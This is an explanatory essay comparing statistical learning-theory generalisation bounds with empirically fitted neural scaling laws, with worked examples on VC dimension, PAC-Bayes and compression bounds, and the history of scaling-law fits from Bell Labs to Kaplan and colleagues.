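# Scaling laws in place of learning theory: how empirical power laws came to forecast deep learning, and whether alignment can rely on the same kind of evidence

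## What do a learning-theory bound and a scaling law each say?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new examples. Its central results, from the 1970s and 1980s, are proven limits on how much a rule's performance can differ between its training data and new data from the same source. A neural scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the measured performance of small neural networks and then extend to estimate how a larger network will perform. Since about 2020, developers of large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, have relied on scaling laws, and hardly at all on the proven limits, to plan their training runs.

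That shift matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers hold that alignment needs a mathematical account of learning or agency before very capable systems exist. Others expect measured regularities to be enough, as they largely were for predicting the performance of language models. Whether that comparison holds depends on what a learning-theory bound and a scaling law each establish, which school algebra and a few numbers are enough to explain.

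### Data, loss and scale

Before training a model, researchers split the data into a training set and a held-out set. The training algorithm adjusts the model using only the training set, so the model's score on the held-out set estimates how well it will do on new data from the same source. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 22.9 billion tokens of web text and reserved 0.66 billion of them for testing. A token is a word or part of a word, and the models chose among 50,257 possible tokens at each step.

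Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average penalty per token on held-out text, measured in nats.

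Suppose the text continues "on the mat", and the model gave these three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, so the loss is their average, 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is exactly 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Some authors use base-2 logarithms and report bits instead of nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because models differ in how they split text into tokens, comparisons across models often use bits per byte of raw text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) scored three Qwen3 models on news articles published after the models' release. The model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits per byte, the 4-billion model 0.66, and the 14-billion model 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03.

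N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. D is the number of training tokens, and C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate C by counting the operations needed for each token. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train.

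### A bound for a finite list of rules

The simplest bound concerns a learner that picks one rule from a finite list, such as one spam filter from a million candidates. Learning theorists call each candidate a hypothesis and the list a hypothesis class, H, with |H| members. A filter's training error is the share of training messages it misclassifies, and its true error is the share it would misclassify over all messages from the same source. The learner can observe only the training error. Among a million filters, some will have a low training error by luck, so the filter with the lowest training error may still have a high true error.

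A sample-complexity bound states how many examples are enough to rule such luck out. Let ε be the largest gap between training error and true error that the learner will tolerate, and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Then this many examples suffice:

n ≥ (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2|H|/δ)

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this in two steps in *Understanding Machine Learning*. The first step considers a single filter, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). A pollster's margin of error rests on the same reasoning. The second step accounts for choosing among |H| filters. The chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Setting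 this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

With a million filters, a tolerance of five percentage points (ε = 0.05) and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the logarithm is ln(200,000,000) = 19.11, and multiplying by 200 gives 3,823 examples. A single filter would need 1,060. A million filters therefore need less than four times as many examples as one, because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm. A trillion filters would need 6,586. Halving ε to 0.025 has a larger effect, quadrupling the requirement for a million filters to about 15,300.

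Given these examples, a learner whose filter has 8% training error can conclude with 99% confidence that its true error is between 3% and 13%. The same sample size is enough for every filter in the class, including the one the training algorithm chooses, and for every possible source of messages, so the learner doesn't need to know how spam is distributed. The result needs no experiment to support it.

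The bound limits the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and true error, but it does not predict either error. If a source labels each message "spam" or "not spam" by the toss of a coin, every filter has a true error of 50%. The bound still holds, and for a filter with a training error of 46% it gives a range of 41% to 51% for the true error, which includes the actual 50%. Before training, a developer therefore cannot use the bound to find out whether the class contains a good filter. A smaller sample may also be enough, because the formula covers the least favourable source and most sources are more favourable.

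The proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source and that the penalty on each lies between 0 and 1. Neither assumption fits language modelling well, because neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other and the cross-entropy penalty has no upper limit. If penalties range over an interval of width w, the bound requires w² times as many examples, or a hundred times as many for a range of 0 to 10.

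In theory, a neural network is also not a finite list of rules, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offer a rough workaround. A computer stores each parameter in, say, 64 bits, so a model with d parameters can take at most 2^(64d) different settings, and the finite formula applies. At ε = 0.05, each parameter then adds about 8,900 examples to the requirement, so the total for a billion parameters is nearly nine trillion. The VC dimension, a more refined measure of a class's richness, handles classes with infinitely many rules, but bounds of this kind stayed very loose for large networks.

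### A curve fitted to measurements

In its simplest form a scaling law is the equation

L = E + a·x^(−b)

where L is the held-out loss and x is one of the quantities N, D or C. Researchers train a series of models at different values of x, measure their losses, and choose E, a and b so that the curve passes as close as possible to the measurements. The term a·x^(−b) is a power law, and b is its exponent. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematical problems. They named E the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches as x grows without limit, and called the power-law term the reducible loss.

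The exponent b determines how fast the reducible loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found a value close to 0.05 for compute, using a formula without a floor. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.891, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 20 doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) presents this as a sign that these models turn resources into accuracy predictably but inefficiently.

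A floor changes the arithmetic for the total loss. The table shows a hypothetical series of models with b = 0.05, a floor of 1.8 nats, and a loss of 3.0 nats for the smallest model.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Reducible loss, L − E | Fall from the row above | Total loss, L | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | | 3.000 | |
| 10 | 1.070 | 10.9% | 2.870 | 4.3% |
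| 100 | 0.953 | 10.9% | 2.753 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.850 | 10.9% | 2.650 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.757 | 10.9% | 2.557 | 3.5% |

On logarithmic axes, equal ratios take up equal distances. The reducible loss falls by the same ratio at every step, so its graph is a straight line with slope −b: ln(L − E) = ln a − b·ln x. The total loss falls by a smaller ratio each time, so its graph bends and flattens towards the floor. No amount of compute would halve the total loss of this series from 3.0 to 1.5, because 1.5 is below the floor.

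Because of the bend, an exponent read directly off a graph can be too low. At any point, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes equals the exponent b multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. At the top of the table that share is 40%, so the raw losses would show a slope of 0.02 where the true exponent is 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly released family of language models, and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse. The same paper refits the data behind Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, and with a floor of about 1.82 nats finds a compute exponent between 0.16 and 0.18. That is more than three times the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues obtained without a floor. The floor could account for much of the difference, though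 perhaps not all of it, because the two groups used different data and methods. At an exponent of 0.17, tenfold compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

An exponent therefore means little unless the floor is reported with it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images together, varied the assumed floor and found that lowering it lowered every fitted exponent. Omitting the floor can also make forecasts less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to a few small Pythia models and used them to forecast larger ones on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without a floor, the forecast for the model with 12 billion parameters was 0.50 nats too low. Adding the floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% for a second set of Pythia models trained on data with fewer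 duplicates.

We should expect the loss to have a floor because natural text is partly unpredictable, which information theory measures as entropy. If a text continued with one of two tokens at random, half the time each, the best possible model would give each a probability of 1/2 and have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, every time. The expected loss of any model exactly equals the entropy of the text plus a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret E as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of the mismatch. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity to derive a scaling law.

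The identity is exact, but a fitted E is still an extrapolation to a model of infinite size. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of E for language. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte, against a loss of 0.638 for the best model measured under the same conditions. If that estimate is right, about 7% of that model's loss is still reducible. The paper treats E as uncertain and repeats its analysis with other values.

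### A guarantee and a forecast

Both formulas relate a quantity of resources to a quantity of error, but they are justified differently. The bound follows from assumptions about how the examples arise, so a developer can evaluate it before collecting any, and no later experiment can contradict it if those assumptions hold. A scaling law is fitted to measurements from several trained models. It then gives a specific number for a model that nobody has built, such as the loss of 2.557 in the last row of the table. That number can be wrong even if every measurement behind it was right.

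*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes a mismatch between the classical bounds and the learning curves that practitioners measure. A learning curve plots error against the number of examples for one source of data. The classical bounds trace only the upper envelope of all such curves, the worst error that any source could produce at each sample size. Practitioners measure the curve for a single source by training on larger and larger samples. To observe the classical rate, they would have to repeat this for many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues develop an alternative theory that treats each source separately, and they prove that only three rates of improvement are possible for a given class of rules. The constants in those rates still depend on the unknown source, so a developer cannot use them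 to compute a particular model's error.

The finite-class formula can also be used to check each measured point on a scaling curve. A finished model is a single rule, fixed before it is scored on held-out data, so |H| = 1, and 1,060 independent examples are enough to estimate its true error rate to within five percentage points. The formula does not justify extrapolating from those points to a model a thousand times larger. The evidence for doing so is that earlier curves, extended in the same way, gave approximately correct predictions.

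## Why did the bounds fail to forecast deep learning?

For a large neural network, the finite-list formula requires trillions of examples. The VC dimension, which comes from a theory Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971, depends only on the ways a class of rules can label a set of examples, not on how many rules the class contains. Using it greatly reduces the number of examples required for simple models, but made almost no difference for the large networks of the 2010s. A decade of attempts to improve the bounds has not produced one that a developer could use to forecast a model's loss.

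### VC dimension and uniform convergence

A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, the class contains a rule that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labellings of three points, provided the points are not in a row. They cannot produce every labelling of any four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of 3, although there are infinitely many of them.

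A low VC dimension limits what a class can fit by luck. If the VC dimension is d, the rules in the class can label n > d examples in at most (en/d)^d different ways. For lines and 1,000 points that is about 744 million, a tiny share of the 2^1000 possible labellings. Apart from some constants, this count replaces |H| in the finite formula. If n is no larger than d, the class may be able to fit any labels, in which case a low training error is no evidence of a low true error.

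Both bounds rest on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every rule in the class at once. The largest gap in the class therefore determines each bound, even if no training run would produce the rule with that gap.

AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters. A uniform bound on the network's error therefore cannot fall below 100% until there are as many examples as parameters, and AlexNet had one photograph for every 50 parameters.

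With 32 bits per parameter and 1.2 million photographs, the finite formula gives an ε of 23.5, so the bound allows AlexNet's true error to be up to 2,350 percentage points above its training error. Even at one bit per parameter, the limit is 416 points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Bringing the limit down to five points at 32 bits per parameter would take about 266 billion photographs, yet AlexNet trained on 1.2 million and classified new photographs well enough to win the ImageNet competition.

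### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation was that the parameter count overstates a network's capacity, because the usual training methods may reach only a small, simple part of what the network could represent. A better measure of capacity would reflect that. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained standard networks with the same settings. The table gives their results for networks trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions).

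| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

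With ten categories, a test accuracy of about 10% is chance. The networks had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. They also fit images made of random noise. On ImageNet, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the task.

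This result rules out explanations based on capacity alone. A uniform bound must hold for every source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. For that source, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error. Any valid uniform bound for this network and number of examples must therefore be at least about 90 points, even for the true labels, where the measured gap was only 14 points. No measure of capacity that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples can bring the bound below that.

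Two other standard tools have the same weakness. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the actual training inputs, so it is close to its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability limits how much a trained model can change when one training example changes, again without regard to the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues from the random-label experiment that training does not reach only simple networks. If it did, training error on the random labels should have been high, and it was not.

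Regularisation doesn't explain why the networks generalise either. The small Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without regularisation and 89.05% with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and randomly cropped training images. Most of its ability to generalise therefore came from something else. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of what the Inception network had.

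The three networks in the table are close in size, and the largest generalised worst. An explanation would have to take account of the data, the architecture and the particular solution that training found.

### Bounds based on the trained weights

Many theorists responded by replacing the parameter count with quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on increasingly large sets of handwritten digits from MNIST. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the weights also moved further with more examples, so two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce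 the error by a factor of 3.3 but increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. A developer relying on the bounds would have concluded that more data makes a network worse. These runs updated the weights after each example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no uniform bound can work, even one restricted to the rules that training produces. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and chooses a class by the sign of the total. A few coordinates of each input carry a weak signal about its class, and the rest, which far outnumber the training examples, contain only noise. After one training step the classifier has learned the signal, but it has also absorbed the noise of each training example.

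For a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct class and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. For a training example, the stored noise matches the example's own noise and adds about 32, bringing the total to about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

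The reversed sample is as likely to arise as the original because the noise is symmetric. So a classifier with almost no true error has 100% error on an ordinary sample. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small set of unlucky samples, but the set must be the same for all classifiers, and here nearly every classifier has its own bad sample. The tightest possible uniform bound is therefore close to 100%, while the real gap is close to zero.

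They found the same pattern in experiments with a two-layer network that learned to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities around the training data, which hardly affect predictions on new inputs but make a uniform bound useless.

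The "may" in the paper's title is appropriate because the proof covers only constructed examples, training without explicit regularisation, and bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do. The proof also does not contradict the classical theorems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning to succeed on every source of data and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one source.

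### Ranking networks instead of predicting their error

A bound with a useless value could still be informative if it ranked networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this with 40 measures, some from proven bounds and others from experiments. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and stopped each run at about the same training loss. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation with the generalisation gap. A value of 1 means the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it exactly reverses the order.

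Parameter count scored −0.175 and a VC-dimension bound −0.251, mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps. A measure from a bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limit how much each layer can amplify its input, scored −0.537. A measure of sharpness, which describes how small a change to the weights is enough to spoil the fit to the training data, scored 0.484, which corresponds to ordering about 74% of pairs correctly.

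That is informative, but sharpness can only be measured after training, and it ranks networks without predicting their error rates. The averages also conceal failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from the same study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. *Position* (2025) still argues that many such measures are fragile.

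*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) may give a general reason for this. It proves that, for models with more parameters than they need to fit their data, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all sources of data. A tight bound needs further assumptions about the algorithm, the source of data, or both.

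### Bounds that are no longer vacuous

PAC-Bayes theory can include such assumptions. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution over networks, called the prior. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution, the posterior, centred near the trained weights. The bound applies to a network drawn at random from the posterior. In place of ln|H|, it contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures, in nats, how much more specific the posterior is than the prior. If many networks with weights near the trained ones work almost equally well, the posterior can be broad and the divergence small.

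Dziugaite and Roy applied this to networks trained on 55,000 MNIST images to sort digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats, whereas counting every 32-bit setting of the parameters would have given about ten million nats. The resulting bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1%, compared with a measured error of 3.4% for the randomised network and 1.8% for the original. Other architectures gave bounds of up to 22.3%.

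These were the first such figures for networks with more parameters than examples, and unlike capacity bounds, they change with the labels. When Dziugaite and Roy randomised the labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound became vacuous, as it should. But they could not have calculated the bound before training the network, because the procedure starts from the trained weights and then runs another 200,000 optimisation steps to find a good posterior.

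For language models, theorists have mostly used compression. If a trained model fits in a file of k bits, it is one of at most 2^k models of that length, so k·ln 2 can replace ln|H| in the formula, with a small correction for not knowing k beforehand. The formula also requires an upper limit on the penalty per token, so theorists mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing.

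Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Guessing at random among its tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. A normally trained version had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. To get a bound below the loss from guessing, they had to train the model in a heavily compressed form from the start. This version's bound of 12.12 bits was fairly close to its measured loss of 10.53, but the model was much worse than the normally trained one and often wrote ungrammatical text.

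Much of the difficulty was that each document counted as a single example, because the tokens within it depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example by using a result about martingales, sequences in which each new deviation averages zero given everything before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression was enough to bound the loss of models in actual use. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, stored at two bits per parameter, the bound was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

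But the guarantees got worse with size, rising to 4.51 bits for the 13-billion-parameter version and 6.39 for the 70-billion one. The larger models had lower training losses, but the penalty for their larger files outweighed the gain. Someone choosing a model by its bound would have chosen the smallest. The bound also covers only contexts that occur in the text used to calculate it, with the next token newly sampled. Newer methods have not made bounds tight in general. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features a model uses rather than the parameters it has, and its bound for Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43.

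*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theory of scale. It covers models trained with the mix of parameters and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, about 20 tokens per parameter. The main term of its bound is the model's file size per training token, in nats, multiplied by the loss from random guessing. At three bits per parameter, the file size is roughly 1/9 of a nat per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so the main term is about 1.2 nats. Smaller terms bring the limit on the generalisation gap to about 1.8 nats, for a model whose training loss is around 2.

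Anyone can compute the main term before training, because it depends only on the planned number of parameters and tokens, the bits per parameter and the vocabulary. The remaining terms require the trained model. One is the loss in accuracy from storing the parameters at three bits, and another reflects how much the penalty varies from token to token. Larger models "provably generalize better" in the sense that both of these terms shrank as the models grew. The main term does not shrink when the number of bits per parameter is fixed. To show that it could shrink, Finzi and colleagues use the shape of a model's loss curve to estimate how much information the model absorbs during training. Their general result assumes that the loss follows a scaling law, which is the regularity a forecaster would want the theory to provide.

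A more basic problem is that even a perfect version of this bound would not forecast a model's loss. Finzi and colleagues divide expected loss into the irreducible error, the amount by which training loss exceeds that error, and the generalisation gap. They note that the gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts for language models that see most of their training text only once. Nearly all the improvement from larger models therefore comes from lower training loss, which generalisation bounds do not predict.

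### Theories of the typical learning curve

Long before this, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, some physicists and computer scientists had tried to predict the learning curve itself. They borrowed methods from statistical mechanics, which predicts the average behaviour of many particles without following each one. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treated training as a random process with a temperature, and calculated the typical error of the resulting networks instead of the worst.

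The approach rests on counting how many rules have each level of true error. A rule with true error e fits n independent examples perfectly with probability (1 − e)^n. If a class contains a million rules with an error of 50%, about one will fit 20 examples by luck, and almost certainly none will fit 30. If it also contains a thousand rules with an error of 10%, about 42 will fit 30 examples, but probably none will fit 100. As more examples rule out the bad rules, the error of the worst rule that still fits falls. Depending on how many rules there are at each level of error, it can fall smoothly, or suddenly when a large group is ruled out at once.

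*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) turned such arguments into proven bounds, often considerably tighter than those from VC theory. The bounds also reproduced sudden drops and power laws in learning curves that VC theory did not explain. Theorists had power-law learning curves for simple models decades before anyone fitted one to a large language model.

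Theorists could not compute the bounds for real networks, because the number of rules at each error level depends on the inputs and on the rule to be learned. Haussler and colleagues say their theory has two disadvantages, since it requires knowledge of the input distribution and covers only finite classes. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or web text. Seung and colleagues used approximations from physics to classify the possible shapes of the learning curve when the network could represent the true rule exactly. When it could not, the approximations generally gave the wrong shape. As far as anyone knows, language models cannot represent the true rule exactly.

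In Bousquet and colleagues' theory, error can fall at three rates: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. These rates describe the best possible learner when some rule in the class makes no errors. Their constants are unknown, so they could not be used to calculate the error of real networks either. Researchers later measured exponents on large networks that were mostly much smaller than those in the textbook rates.

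### Were the bounds ever meant as forecasts?

Learning theorists can reasonably reply that they built the bounds to guarantee performance, not to predict it. A guarantee that also covers the hardest data source will overstate the error on photographs.

The defence is less convincing as a description of what researchers hoped for. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire set out in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* to unite "the popular statistical physics and VC dimension theories of learning curves", which suggests that at least some theorists of that period expected VC theory to describe how error falls with data. Jiang and colleagues later tested measures from the theory explicitly as predictors of the generalisation gap.

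Nagarajan and Kolter give the clearest list of what the field wanted from a bound. It should be small, change with a network's width and depth as the real gap does, apply to the network as trained, and grow with the share of wrong labels. They added that it should shrink with more data at the same rate as the error. No bound that they knew of met even the first four requirements at once. A bound that met all five would have been close to a forecasting tool, although it would still have needed the training error as an input.

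None of this was a promise that theory would predict a particular network's error before it was trained. Most of these researchers wanted theory to explain why networks generalise and to get the trends right. It is fairer to say that the bounds did not forecast deep learning than that they forecast it wrongly.

The defence is also weaker than it may seem. A bound above 100% guarantees nothing, so the classical theorems did not do their intended job for a network like AlexNet. The newer bounds do guarantee something, but mostly for networks that already exist, and a test set gives a tighter guarantee for those. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could place an upper limit on the original networks' error only half a percentage point above the measured value, while their PAC-Bayes bounds were more than 14 points above it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model has no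 network to test yet and needs an estimate of that model's total loss.

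## How were the scaling laws found, and how is one fitted?

In 1993, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories faced a small version of that decision. Training its new network for reading handwritten digits on the full database of 60,000 digits would take three weeks. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) estimated the network's final error beforehand by extrapolating from three smaller training sets. One of the five authors, Vladimir Vapnik, had co-founded the theory behind the VC bounds. Over the next three decades, other groups extended this kind of forecast to other tasks, and then to model size and compute.

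### Extrapolating a learning curve

The Bell Labs group had too many candidate classifiers to train them all on the full database. They could train each one on a small sample and keep the one with the lowest test error, but that classifier might not be the best on the full database, because learning curves can cross. Cortes and colleagues describe a case in which the best of three classifiers at 10,000 training examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000.

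Their method uses the training error as well as the test error. As the number of examples n grows, the test error falls. The training error rises, because a larger set is harder to fit. They modelled both as power laws that approach a common value, a:

test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The test and training errors add up to 2a for any n. Their difference is 2b/n^α, which plots as a straight line against n on logarithmic axes. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 10% and a training error of 2% with 1,000 examples, and 8% and 4% with 4,000. The sum is 12% both times, so a is 6%. Quadrupling the data halved the difference from 8 points to 4, so α is 1/2. With 64,000 examples the difference should be 1 point, which gives a test error of 6.5%.

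Cortes and colleagues first tried this on simple linear classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained on up to 2,560 digits, and the extended curves closely matched the errors they measured at up to 15,360. For the new network, a modified version of LeNet, the forecast error at 60,000 digits was less than half of LeNet's. They went ahead with the three weeks of training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

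They saw some theoretical basis for the curve. The statistical-mechanics calculations of Seung and colleagues supported power laws with exponents between 1/2 and 1, and the exponents measured at Bell Labs were in that range. But they still had to estimate a, b and α for a given classifier from training runs. The group also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which none of the theories explained.

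Data is the only resource in this method. In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) applied the same idea to decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests. They used the fitted curve to estimate how much data an acceptable error rate would require.

### Exponents in four domains

By 2017, deep networks had replaced these classifiers in most applications, but nobody knew whether the networks' learning curves had a common shape. Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured these curves at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, using about 50 years of GPU time (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They divided each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for every subset. The last column of the table follows from the exponent.

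| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% |
| Classifying photographs | Share of photographs wrong | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% |

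Most theoretical work had suggested an exponent of 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, four times the data would halve the error. At the exponent for next-word prediction, halving the loss would take nearly 39,000 times the data, even if the loss had no floor. Anyone who trusted the theoretical exponent would have planned for far too little data. In the translation experiments, Hestness and colleagues tried to match the theory's assumptions by holding the model size fixed and using the theory's measure of error. The exponents rose to between 0.30 and 0.36, still short of 0.5.

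Changing the network's design raised or lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. For next-word prediction, two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time, had exponents within about 1% of each other. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small data sets, since curves with equal slopes on logarithmic axes never cross. This conclusion is more optimistic than the warning from Bell Labs, and it is based on only a few designs.

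The power law also covered only part of each curve. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing, so including those runs would have distorted the fit. The largest runs tended to have higher errors than the power law predicted. For the language models, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Their curves therefore describe well-tuned networks. But a researcher who adjusts only the runs that miss the prediction will make the power law look more reliable than it is.

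### Adding model size and compute

Hestness and colleagues fitted one curve for error against data and another for the best model size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. For six image data sets and three text ones, they trained networks at every combination of several model sizes and several amounts of data. With the data fixed, a larger model helped until the error levelled off, at a value that depended on the amount of data. With the model fixed, more data helped until the error levelled off at a value that depended on the model. A sum of two power laws and a constant behaves in this way:

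error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They added a correction for models so small that they do no better than chance. To test the formula, they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and forecast the errors for the larger combinations of network and dataset size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the forecasts differed from the measured errors by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average difference was 0.5% and the standard deviation was 1.7%.

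Rosenfeld and colleagues open their paper by asking how much data and how big a model a given performance would require, and the formula can be used to estimate both. They also derived the combination of model size and data that reaches a chosen error with the least compute. Their networks had at most about 45 million parameters, not counting word embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each word).

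Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the measurements to larger language models. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, making sure that the other resources did not limit the model's performance.

| Resource | How they measured it | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling |
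|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Models of many sizes, trained almost until they stopped improving | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Tokens, D | One large model on subsets of the text, stopped when held-out loss no longer fell | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Compute, C | The best model size for each budget | 0.050 | 3.4% |

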